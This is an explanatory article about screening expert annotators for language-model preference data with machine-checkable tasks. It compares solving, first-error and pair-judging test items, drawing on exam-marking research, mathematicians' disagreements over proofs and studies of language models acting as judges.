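# Screening expert annotators with verifiable-answer tasks

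## What it means to screen experts with checkable answers

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to read the models' answers and say which ones are better. Almost anyone can do this for everyday questions. For a proof in analysis or a repair to a database program, the companies hire expert annotators, such as mathematicians and programmers, who use their specialist knowledge to label or compare the answers. One way to choose these experts is to screen them with verifiable-answer tasks. Applicants work through problems whose results a computer can mark, and the company admits those who score well enough. Most of the paid work that follows can't be marked this way, so the method depends on success on checkable problems carrying over to uncheckable ones.

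### From comparisons to a reward model

The basic task is the preference comparison, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better, often with a grade such as "slightly" or "much". The preferred answer may still be incorrect. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use people's choices as a stand-in for what people want from an answer because nobody can write a formula for it. It is also far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

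From many comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the recipe in detail. Its team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. One ranking therefore yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The difference between two answers' scores, r(A) and r(B), fixes the predicted probability that a person will choose A:

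P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce these penalties across the whole collection, and the developer then tunes the language model to write answers that score highly. A wrong label pulls the scores towards the worse answer, and the language model then produces more answers of that kind.

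### Why specialist answers need specialist raters

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions and software engineering work experience for code, reasoning that people without deep expertise cannot give useful feedback on hard tasks. They also point out that a rule can check the answer to a mathematics or competitive programming problem, but not whether a story is engaging. Much expert work is only partly checkable. For example, a rule may be able to check the number at the end of a mathematical answer but not the explanation leading up to it. Choosing between two such explanations is an open-ended comparison, a judgment of which free-form answer is better that cannot be checked mechanically.

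Expertise in a neighbouring speciality may not be enough. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared "deep-expert" with "near-expert" assessments of AI-written research reports. A language-model judge agreed more closely with the near-experts. When the researchers showed people the model's reasoning on points of disagreement, those in the near-expert setting also deferred to it more often. This suggests that deep experts contribute something that neither a general researcher nor a model supplies, though it does not prove the deep experts right.

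### How companies find experts in 2026

Developers often buy this labour from data companies. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and reports top rates of $150 an hour or more. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Lambert notes that mathematicians and programmers are in such demand that buyers have to book them weeks ahead.

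Annotation companies rely heavily on credentials in their marketing. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge and New York Magazine, and the Chinese version of his report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), mentions that Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and that Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. It also follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, through Mercor's hiring process. "Melvin", an AI system with a man's voice, interviewed her on camera and asked specific questions about her CV. She received an offer some weeks later, but first had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software.

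These steps establish who a person is and what she has done before, but not how well she judges answers. A person's own description of her expertise can also be nearly useless. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), workers on the crowdsourcing site Prolific decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Workers who had declared expertise in English scored 68.5%, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. A small local group of students with language expertise scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The paper's explanation is that Prolific's question about "English language" expertise probably failed to convey that it meant linguistics, so expertise may well have mattered even though the question did not identify who had it.

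### Marking applicants against the researchers' own labels

The usual remedy is a test in which the researchers label some examples themselves and count how often the applicant agrees. A gold label is one that someone fixes in advance as the correct answer for marking annotators. The InstructGPT team looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own rankings and also checked how applicants handled sensitive material. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) likewise defined a labeler's accuracy as how often they chose the summary the researchers preferred. Its labelers averaged 73%, while guessing would give 50%.

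Even when the researchers are competent judges, agreement with them is an imprecise standard. In that summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Passing such a test may not make annotators more consistent, either. The InstructGPT team also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group. The screening had other aims besides consistency, so this is not a clean experiment, but it is a reason to doubt that agreement with the researchers proves quality.

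Screening applicants by their agreement with researchers' gold labels fails with experts, because an applicant may know more than the person who wrote the labels. Suppose that on pairs of specialist answers the researchers are right 70% of the time, an applicant is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68, so the applicant would fail a 75% cutoff. A perfect applicant would also fail, with 70%, while one who gave the same answers as the researchers, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

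### Answer keys that a machine can apply

A verifiable item is a task whose result a machine can mark right or wrong against an answer key, so the mark does not depend on whether a researcher finds the applicant's reasoning persuasive. Answer keys come in three kinds.

The simplest check compares an expert's response with a stored final answer. For example, the expert might have to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The stored answer is 400, and any other response is wrong.

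For programmers, the answer key is usually a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the correct outputs. If the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list, the suite might require 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. A program that sorts the list and returns one number from the middle passes the first test but fails the second, because the median of four numbers is halfway between the middle two.

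A proof checker can verify answers to mathematics problems that ask for a proof instead of a number. The applicant receives a precise statement, such as "the sum of two even integers is even", and writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results.

In each example the expert produces the work, so each is a solving item. In a judging item, the expert assesses someone else's work, and the developer already knows whether that work is correct. An expert who is good at one kind of item may not be good at the other. Material for judging items is easy to find in mathematics, where, as Lambert observes, developers already pair a response that reaches the correct answer with one that does not. Someone competent still has to prepare a correct answer key, but a developer can pay for that once and then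 mark any number of applicants, including those who know far more than its own staff.

### Before the work and during it

Developers use items with known answers at two points. Before any paid labelling, they use a screening test to decide which experts to admit. Later, they mix hidden audit items into the ordinary work to check whether admitted experts are still performing well.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested labelers both before and during the main phase of work. The labelers read model-written solutions to mathematics problems and marked each step as right or wrong. To qualify, they worked through 30 problems on which the researchers had already marked the faulty steps, and had to match these gold labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each round of work. They removed some labelers whose results fell too far and used the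 common mistakes to write teaching material for the rest. The gold labels were still the researchers' own, which was workable because the researchers could follow the solutions.

Even when the items are identical, an admission test measures what a person can do when she knows that a job depends on it, while an audit measures what she does on an ordinary working day.

### One applicant, from the test to a real comparison

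Hanna, an invented applicant, has a doctorate in number theory. Her screening test contains counting problems with stored answers, two short proofs to write in Lean, and several written arguments that she must accept or reject. She does well and starts work.

One of her first comparisons concerns a first-year student's question about why a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, must be bounded. Answer A is a correct proof in six dense lines. Answer B is a friendly page with a picture. It explains that continuity gives the function an upper bound near each point, then takes the largest of those bounds as a bound for the whole interval. That last step is wrong because there are infinitely many points, and infinitely many bounds need not have a largest. The same reasoning would falsely imply that 1/x is bounded on the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 left out.

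Label quality is how often an expert's comparisons match those a careful, well-informed person would make. To get this comparison right, Hanna needs knowledge, skill at judging other people's work, effort, and agreement with the developer about what counts as better.

Solving items test her knowledge fairly directly. If she can prove the theorem in Lean, she knows why the closed interval matters. But she could still miss the error in answer B, because spotting a gap in somebody else's fluent prose is a different skill from avoiding it in her own proof. A judging item can test that skill by asking her to assess answer B, which the developer already knows is flawed.

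Effort is harder to measure. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat it as something the annotator chooses and the company cannot see. In one version of their model, the annotator gives a real judgment on some fraction of items and picks at random on the rest. If Hanna is right 95% of the time when she reads properly, but reads only 60% of the pairs that way, her accuracy drops to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. An admission test would miss this because she presumably tries her best on it, but hidden audit items can catch it if she cannot tell them from ordinary work. A person's effort can also change with working conditions. For one worker in Dzieza's report, the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

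Now suppose that someone repairs the gap in answer B. Both answers are correct, but Hanna prefers the short proof while a colleague prefers the page with the picture. An answer key can't settle their disagreement. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, show how wide such differences can be. They admitted only programmers who made no mistakes on eight checkable comparisons, such as which of two programs had more comments. The 73 programmers who did the annotation then rated their preference between two working programs on a six-point scale. Two people rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had chosen among the six points at random. The researchers deliberately chose matters of taste, so most expert comparisons will probably show less disagreement, but here programmers with perfect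 test scores still did not share a common preference.

Experts also tend to disagree more on difficult cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between subject-matter experts labelling texts was 93% on texts that different language models labelled alike and 60% on texts the models labelled differently. Wang and colleagues handled disagreement by keeping the three closest ratings of each pair and dropping the pair if even those were too far apart. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should treat disagreement among experts as part of what they study rather than as a data-cleaning problem.

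Written instructions can partly settle which answer an annotator should prefer. The InstructGPT team told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same answer could win under one instruction and lose under the other. Under a rule that correctness outranks readability, answer B would lose in Hanna's original pair. When both answers are correct, that rule doesn't help choose between them, and the developer has to say whether it wants the six-line answer or the page-long one.

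## Testing experts on solving problems or on judging solutions

Hanna's screening test mixed problems to solve with arguments to accept or reject. Applicants will spend only limited time on a test, so the developer has to decide how to divide that time between the two. A computer can mark solving items, and few people pass them by luck. But Hanna's paid work is reading model-written answers, so a test made up of solving items helps only if people who can solve a problem can also judge a solution to it.

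### One problem in three formats

One problem in elementary number theory is to count the whole numbers x from 1 to 105 whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 105. The answer is 8. Since 105 = 3 × 5 × 7, the square must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by each of those three primes. For each prime p, that happens exactly when x leaves a remainder of 1 or p − 1, so there are two possibilities per prime. These can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and each combination fits exactly one x in the range.

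In the solving format, the applicant sees the question and types a number. She has to know some theory, think of a method and carry it out without mistakes. Only the number is graded, so an applicant who reaches 8 by luck gets the same mark as one who proves it.

In the first-error format, she reads a numbered solution and names the first wrong step, or answers that there is none:

1. The square leaves a remainder of 1, so 105 divides x² − 1, which equals (x − 1)(x + 1).
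2. Therefore 105 divides x − 1 or 105 divides x + 1.
3. In the range from 1 to 105, the first case gives x = 1 and the second gives x = 104.
4. So there are two such numbers.

Step 2 is wrong. If x is 29, the product is 28 × 30 = 840, which is 8 × 105, although neither 28 nor 30 is a multiple of 105. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from step 2, so an applicant who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. She has to follow someone else's method and tell the original mistake apart from its consequences, though she doesn't have to invent a method herself.

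In the pair format, she reads two complete solutions and picks the better one. The developer has already verified that exactly one is correct. If the four steps above are paired with the correct argument, an applicant who has solved the problem can skip the reasoning and choose the solution whose final answer is 8. The developer can make her read the reasoning by using a flawed solution that also reaches 8, such as one that relies on the rule that any number with three different prime factors has eight such x. That rule fails for 30, which has only four (1, 11, 19 and 29).

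The pair format most resembles paid comparison work, but in real work both answers may be right or both may be wrong, and the expert doesn't know which situation she is in.

### What predicts accurate exam marking

The most direct way to test whether good solvers are good judges would be to have the same experts solve a set of problems and judge other people's solutions to them. Research on exam marking comes fairly close. Exam boards need to know whom to hire, and their researchers have compared markers with different levels of subject knowledge and marking experience.

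Suto and Nadas, in *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, a 2007 article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, compared two kinds of marker on mathematics and physics questions from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. All the markers had a relevant degree, but only the "experts" had taught the subject and marked exams before. Both groups marked the same sample answers, and the researchers compared their marks with those of the Principal Examiner, the person in charge of the marking. The groups differed significantly on 1 of 20 mathematics questions and 2 of 13 physics questions, and these differences were small. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 20 questions. The non-experts had help from a meeting at which the Principal Examiner went over their marking, which improved their accuracy more than it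 improved the experts'.

A second study, *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (Suto and Nádas, 2008), included people who knew less. In it, 42 people in five groups marked answers to 23 biology questions from an international version of the GCSE. The main sample had 50 pupils' answers to each question.

| Marker group | Average agreement with the Principal Examiner |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
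| Biology teachers new to marking | 92% |
| Biology graduates | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 88% |
| People without university education | 87% |

The experienced examiners disagreed with the Principal Examiner on 6% of answers, and the non-graduates on 13%. Nearly all of that gap came from ten questions on which markers had to evaluate what a pupil had written. The other thirteen only required them to match or spot something simple, such as a letter or a number, and every group marked these almost perfectly.

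For the ten harder questions, the best predictor of accuracy was a marker's highest level of education in any subject, followed by education in biology, teaching experience and marking experience, in that order. Oddly, general education predicted biology marking better than biology education did. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that a marker mainly has to interpret the mark scheme, the written account of what earns credit, as its author intended.

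That explanation also limits how useful the study is to a developer. Hanna has no mark scheme when she compares two proofs, so she needs to know more than a biology marker does. The markers were also grading school questions, which most graduates in the subject could presumably answer. The two studies suggest that once people know enough to answer a question, further experience does little to improve their marking. They don't show whether this holds for judges working near the limit of what they can solve, and developers hire experts mostly for questions that hard.

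The same caution applies to results on markers' specialisms. In *Who should mark our science exams?*, Pointer (2014) studied the 125 hardest-to-mark answers in a combined science exam run by the exam board AQA. Biologists had about a 93% chance of marking an answer of average difficulty correctly, whether it concerned biology, chemistry or physics. Chemists' and physicists' results varied more between subjects, but the margins of error overlapped. A biologist who can mark school physics may still be unable to follow a physics research paper.

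English essays have no final answer to check against, so marking them is closer to open-ended comparison. Meadows and Billington (2010), in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, had 97 GCSE English examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects mark 199 part-scripts. Overall, the groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues (2013), in *A review of literature on marking reliability research*, report that in Meadows and Billington's research, trainee teachers marked short answers as reliably as experienced examiners, but experienced examiners were the most reliable on long answers.

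If undergraduates can match the best examiners, a developer learns more by testing each person's marking than by sorting people by background. The physics results suggest that a short test might work, because markers who were accurate on the simple questions also tended to be accurate on the complex ones. Suto and Nadas suggested using the simple questions to screen people for the harder marking, though they found no such pattern in mathematics. Self-ratings would be a poor substitute, because among physics graduates new to marking, the more confident ones were less accurate.

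### Mathematicians who disagree about the same proof

An exam marker can consult the mark scheme or the Principal Examiner, but a research mathematician reading a new proof has only her own judgment, and mathematicians sometimes disagree even about elementary proofs. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the proof an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most didn't change their minds. They seem not to have merely overlooked a gap, since they still thought the proof good enough after seeing the objection.

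This is a problem for judging items, because an applicant could fail one for holding a reasonable opinion. But the problem may be confined to unusual or borderline arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. There was strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that many colleagues might not share their view. A developer can therefore write judging items with dependable answer keys if the flaw is a plainly false statement, like step 2 above, but items whose flaw is too little detail are much riskier.

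Agreement is harder to get on the material that expert annotators now read. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people independently graded AI-written answers to 18 of the questions, which produced 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. On an overall scale from 0 to 3, two graders gave the same score 56.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40. This implies that chance agreement was about 27%, since (56.2 − 27) / (100 − 27) = 0.40.

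The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Developers need experts mainly for judging the logic. Agreement would probably be higher among the benchmark's regular graders, who know their own questions better than the graders in this check did.

Even specialists in a problem's area can disagree about a proof, though. For the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 referees with expertise in the areas of the ten problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Two or three referees read each of 39 AI-written proofs without knowing which system had produced it. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic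 Proof Verification* (2026) later tried to turn these verdicts into a test for automatic graders. Its researchers dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors, which would have left 29 or 30 proofs, and then kept only those on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, of which 13 were flawed.

The disagreement was partly about which repairs counted as small and which as large. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's result as "six or seven" out of ten because some proofs were close to the pass threshold. Two referees can find the same gap and still rate the proof differently. This is a reason for a screening test to ask where the error is instead of how serious it is.

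The referees' reports also show that a judge of AI-written mathematics has to notice when a smoothly written sentence skips an argument, and ask for it. The AI systems tended to write out routine steps meticulously and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Sometimes they claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result.

A judge's confidence doesn't help much in sorting good verdicts from bad. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked model-written proofs as correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% of them as uncertain. Those were different problems from the ones above, so the judges may have been right to be confident. But with so few flags, a developer could hardly use them to find the bad labels. The project did set a minimum level of knowledge, and gave undergraduate-level problems only to judges who were qualified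 to evaluate them.

There is some evidence that comparing solutions is easier than judging one on its own. *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) had 38 mathematicians compare proofs of the same proposition for how well they explained it, and found extremely high agreement. This is surprising because explanatory value sounds more subjective than validity. Tisi and colleagues report a similar argument from exam research, that people are better at choosing between two scripts than at placing one script on a scale. However, a ranking built from many paired choices can be stable even when single choices are not, and a developer often buys only a few labels for each pair of answers.

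### Judging code before running it

For code, the developer can check a programmer's judgment by running the program. Suppose a programmer reads two functions that decide whether a year is a leap year, one of which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. She says which function is right, and the developer then runs both on 1900, which was not a leap year. The function that checks only divisibility by 4 wrongly identifies 1900 as a leap year, so the developer can tell whether the programmer chose correctly.

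Few studies directly measure how often professional programmers choose well in such a test, so a developer who hires programmers will probably have to collect its own data. The nearest figures are for language models. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a group at the National University of Singapore had 14 models evaluate model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school pupils. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback as correct but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

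A judge who accepts most flawed work can still score well on a badly designed test. If 80% of the items show correct work, someone who accepts 96% of it and catches 25% of the flawed work scores 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 82%. Someone who accepts everything without reading scores 80%. Whether or not programmers share the models' bias, a developer who uses accept-or-reject items should score correct and flawed work separately and require a decent result on each. Pair items avoid this problem because the applicant can't accept both.

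### Language models that solve and judge the same questions

Researchers can have language models both solve a question and judge solutions to it as often as they like, which allows the direct comparison that is missing for people. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and added 40 corrected questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, and the researchers set aside the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. They then used five of the models as judges and, among other tasks, asked them to choose between a correct response and an incorrect one.

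The models judged well mostly on questions they had answered correctly themselves. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, agreed with the human annotators at a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. A smaller model, Phi-4, fell from 0.67 to −0.08, which is slightly worse than chance.

GPT-4o had trouble judging answers to questions it had failed mostly because it didn't know the correct answer, not because those questions are harder for anybody to judge. When the researchers gave it a correct answer written by a person, its kappa on those questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83. Giving it its own answer as a guide lowered its kappa to 0.16. An applicant who sees the correct solution can do well on judging items by comparing it with the solution she is judging, so the developer should withhold it if the test is meant to measure her own knowledge.

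Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee judging its solutions well. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, tested several models on pairs of responses and found that better solvers were generally better judges. Yet the models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. When the researchers supplied the correct answers, judging accuracy rose to about 95%. The models also solved problems less well when their task was to evaluate someone else's response, which suggests that they failed to use their ability to solve the problems when judging. Sun and colleagues then trained one model to write its own solution before judging and rewarded it for getting both right, which raised its average judging accuracy from 67.0% to 72.7%. A developer could similarly ask experts to work out an answer before reading the two responses, though this may not help people as it helped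 the model.

The difference between the two ends of that range can outweigh a large difference in solving ability. Suppose one judge can solve 90% of problems and judges 65% of those correctly, while another can solve 70% and judges 85% of those correctly. If both guess between the two responses on problems they can't solve, the first is right on 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 63.5% of pairs and the second on 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 74.5%. A test of solving ability would therefore select the less accurate judge.

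Solving a problem and finding the first error in a solution show the same partial overlap. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 problems and, separately, find the earliest wrong step in a written solution to each. On the harder half, GPT-5 correctly assessed 70.5% of the solutions to problems it had solved and 24.6% of the solutions to problems it hadn't. Mismatches occurred in both directions. For example, GPT-4 failed to find 1/a + 1/b from a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42, but correctly recognised that a written solution contained no mistake.

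The absolute scores in that study are not very reliable because the marking required the exact step number. By that standard, the models located the error in at most 10% of the flawed solutions. In one case, GPT-4 accurately described the false claim about the signs of sine and cosine that the human annotator had marked, but it got no credit because it gave the number of the next step. Applicants could lose marks in the same way, so the steps in a first-error item need visible numbers and an unambiguous starting point.

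A more recent result further weakens the link between solving and judging. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* found that open-weight models did as well as the leading models at grading AI-written proofs as pass or fail, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) does not name a best judge, because the top performer changed across samples and benchmarks. If the leading models are also better at solving math problems, as one would expect, their extra ability gave them no advantage in judging proofs.

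These findings about models carry over to people only weakly. A human expert who can't solve a problem often knows it, and can look something up, take another hour or decline the task, whereas the judging models had to give a verdict from what they already knew. The models in *No Free Labels* also ranged from weak to fairly strong. Applicants with doctorates in the same field will differ less in what they can solve, so care and patience could matter more in determining which of them judge best. Human experts can also get bored, unlike models. It is probably still true of people that someone who can't work out the right answer will struggle to judge other answers, and that someone who can may still judge them badly.

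### Guessing and preparation

Solving items are much harder to pass by guessing. If a test has ten items and the pass mark is eight, a person who guesses at random has about a 1 in 18 chance of passing with pair items, and about 1 in 13,000 with first-error items like the one above, which offer four steps and "no error". The chance is lower still with typed answers, if the answers are not obvious. An applicant might well guess 8 for the number theory question, so it would be safer to ask for the smallest x greater than 1, which is 29.

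Negative marks can remove the expected gain from guessing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, a blank submission scored zero but an incorrect proof could score below zero, partly because someone had to read it. On pair items, giving one mark for a right choice and minus one for a wrong choice makes a random guess worth zero on average, though a lucky guesser can still pass.

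A computer can mark all three formats, but some take more work to prepare than others. A solving item needs a question and a correct answer. A judging item also needs a wrong solution that would fool a careless reader, and somebody has to check that it contains the intended flaw and no earlier one. But applicants may finish a judging item faster because they don't have to find a method, which would let the developer fit more items into the same hour.

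A fourth kind of item combines some of these strengths: the developer shows a flawed solution and asks for a case that breaks it. For step 2 above, the applicant could type 29, and a computer would confirm that 105 divides 28 × 30 but divides neither 28 nor 30. For the faulty leap-year function, she could type 1900. She has to read someone else's work critically, as in the paid job, and is very unlikely to pass by chance. However, many flaws have no such case. For example, a proof may skip an essential argument and still reach a true conclusion.

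### Choosing the format for the work

If the developer mainly worries that applicants lack the knowledge they claim, problems to solve are the right place to start. A few are enough, if they are as hard as the questions the expert will later read. Harder problems select for speed and inventiveness, which the job hardly uses, and exclude people who can recognise a sound argument they would never have thought of.

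For comparison work, most of the test should consist of pairs of solutions. In some pairs, both solutions should reach the same final answer, and the flawed one should be fluent and well laid out. Once an applicant has shown enough knowledge, the developer should give the judging score more weight than the solving score. Pairs also suit hidden audit items, because an expert who is comparing solutions all day would notice a request to solve a problem.

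First-error items fit work in which experts label individual steps, as they did for PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They are also useful for comparison work when the test has to be short, because each one is much harder to guess than a pair. If the experts will mostly compare answers that are all correct, none of these formats tests the main part of the job. A few solving items can still screen out people who wouldn't notice a wrong answer, but the developer needs another way to check whether those who pass share its idea of a good explanation.

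## Building test items and checking their answer keys

A developer can use a language model to produce both the right and the wrong answer in a judging pair. If the problem is checkable, a computer can separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the wrong ones often read just as well. The developer still has to choose which two answers to pair, and to make sure the answer key is right, because a wrong key takes more marks from good applicants than from weak ones.

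### From a checkable problem to a pair of solutions

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers x from 1 to 1,001 whose cube leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,001. The answer is 9, which a computer can confirm by trying every x. Since 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, the cube must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by each of those primes. So x can have three remainders for 7 (1, 2 and 4), one for 11 (1) and three for 13 (1, 3 and 9). That gives 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 combinations, and each matches exactly one x in the range.

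The developer first asks a model the same question many times and grades the final answers automatically. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this method to make 350 pairs of right and wrong answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and dropped questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. A human expert may find the same pair easy, which is one reason to try it out before using it for screening.

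Suppose that 13 of 20 answers to the cube problem are 9, six are 27 and one is 3. The answer 27 comes from claiming that a cubic equation has three solutions for every prime, when it has at most three. This is a good flaw for a test because it sounds like a theorem the applicant knows. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably get this problem right every time, so a developer who wants natural mistakes needs harder problems or an older model. The developer can also insert an error into a correct solution, but should then pair the altered solution with a correct one that the model wrote separately. Otherwise, the applicant only has to find the line that differs.

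The developer can find the most persuasive wrong solutions by ranking them with a reward model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used this method to select solutions for labeling. Of the solutions with a wrong final answer, labelers were shown those that the current reward model rated highest, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The labels were collected as training data, but the same ranking would work for test items.

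The two solutions should also match in length and style. Tan and colleagues took both from the same model because a judge might otherwise recognise a model's style and not check the reasoning. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses a more deliberate method. Each of its 15 questions has a checklist of ten points an answer should contain, and each point has a false statement written to match its topic, often a common misconception. When an answer lacks a point, the false statement usually takes its place, so a judge can't find the gap from the answer's length or topics.

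A developer can check a finished set of pairs for such shortcuts by scoring a few simple rules on it. If the longer solution is correct in 70% of the pairs, someone who always picks the longer one will score 70%. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish et al., 2021) reports a check of this kind on a reading test with four options per question. Choosing the option that shared the most words with the passage gave 26.6% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

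The order of the two solutions can matter too. Tan and colleagues showed each pair to model judges twice, in both orders, and counted contradictory choices as wrong. Applicants would remember the first showing, so it is simpler to randomise the order for them.

Finally, the developer gives the pair, without the key, to a few experts whose work it already trusts. *Thomson* (2026), which sets out a workflow for producing expert gold labels, has experts label independently before any discussion, because one confident expert could otherwise decide the label for everyone. The developer can also ask each expert what the error is and how long it took to find. If all of them find it within a minute, the pair is probably too easy.

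If experts disagree with the answer key, the developer should recheck the key but not automatically adopt the experts' answer. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. They were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims with known answers, even though they knew their full payment depended on hidden tests.

### The entry test for PRM800K

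The 2023 project that produced PRM800K is a useful case because its researchers published how they graded the entry test. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labelers could mark a step right, wrong, or neutral, with neutral meaning technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. In the main phase, a task ended at the first step marked wrong, so labelers were in effect looking for the first error.

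For the 30 questions in the entry test, the researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. That wording seems to allow more than one acceptable response, which helps when two careful readers would place the same mistake one step apart. If each question counted once, the required 75% agreement meant agreeing on at least 23 of the 30.

Such a test also needs enough correct solutions to show whether a labeler can recognise sound work. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct final answer. If the entry test had the same mix, about four of its 30 solutions were correct, which is too few.

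A machine could have checked the final answers but could not have determined which step was wrong, so the test depended on researchers who could follow the mathematics. If nobody on a developer's staff knows a proof's speciality, the developer has to buy the gold label from another expert or build the item so that a machine can check it.

### Entry tests in recent expert projects

Projects that hired experts in 2025 and 2026 usually describe their tests in a sentence or two and rarely show the items. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026) describes the closest example to a pure solving test. Three industry experts from Alibaba's internal crowdsourcing platform first had to pass a test of ten tasks in writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The test resembled the job, which included writing queries for a benchmark.

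Other projects test subject knowledge and understanding of the labelling task separately. *ProfBench* (2025), which hired people with PhDs, MBAs or equivalent experience, checked both their domain expertise and their understanding of the annotation task. *Xpertbench* (2026) required experts to take an exam in their field and then complete a trial task under the same instructions as the real job. At least one senior annotator reviewed the trial and could return it for revision or reject it.

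In *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), the students who checked whether science and mathematics questions were well formed had to score at least 80% on ten items. They then had to complete a calibration round, a practice session that aligns people's use of the labels.

Some projects select annotators by credentials alone. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) recruited 30 specialists who each met at least two of three conditions, such as holding a PhD or having published at leading conferences. Three experts independently examined each annotated paper instead of the project testing the specialists. This protects the finished data, but it triples the reading and couldn't be kept up over many thousands of comparisons.

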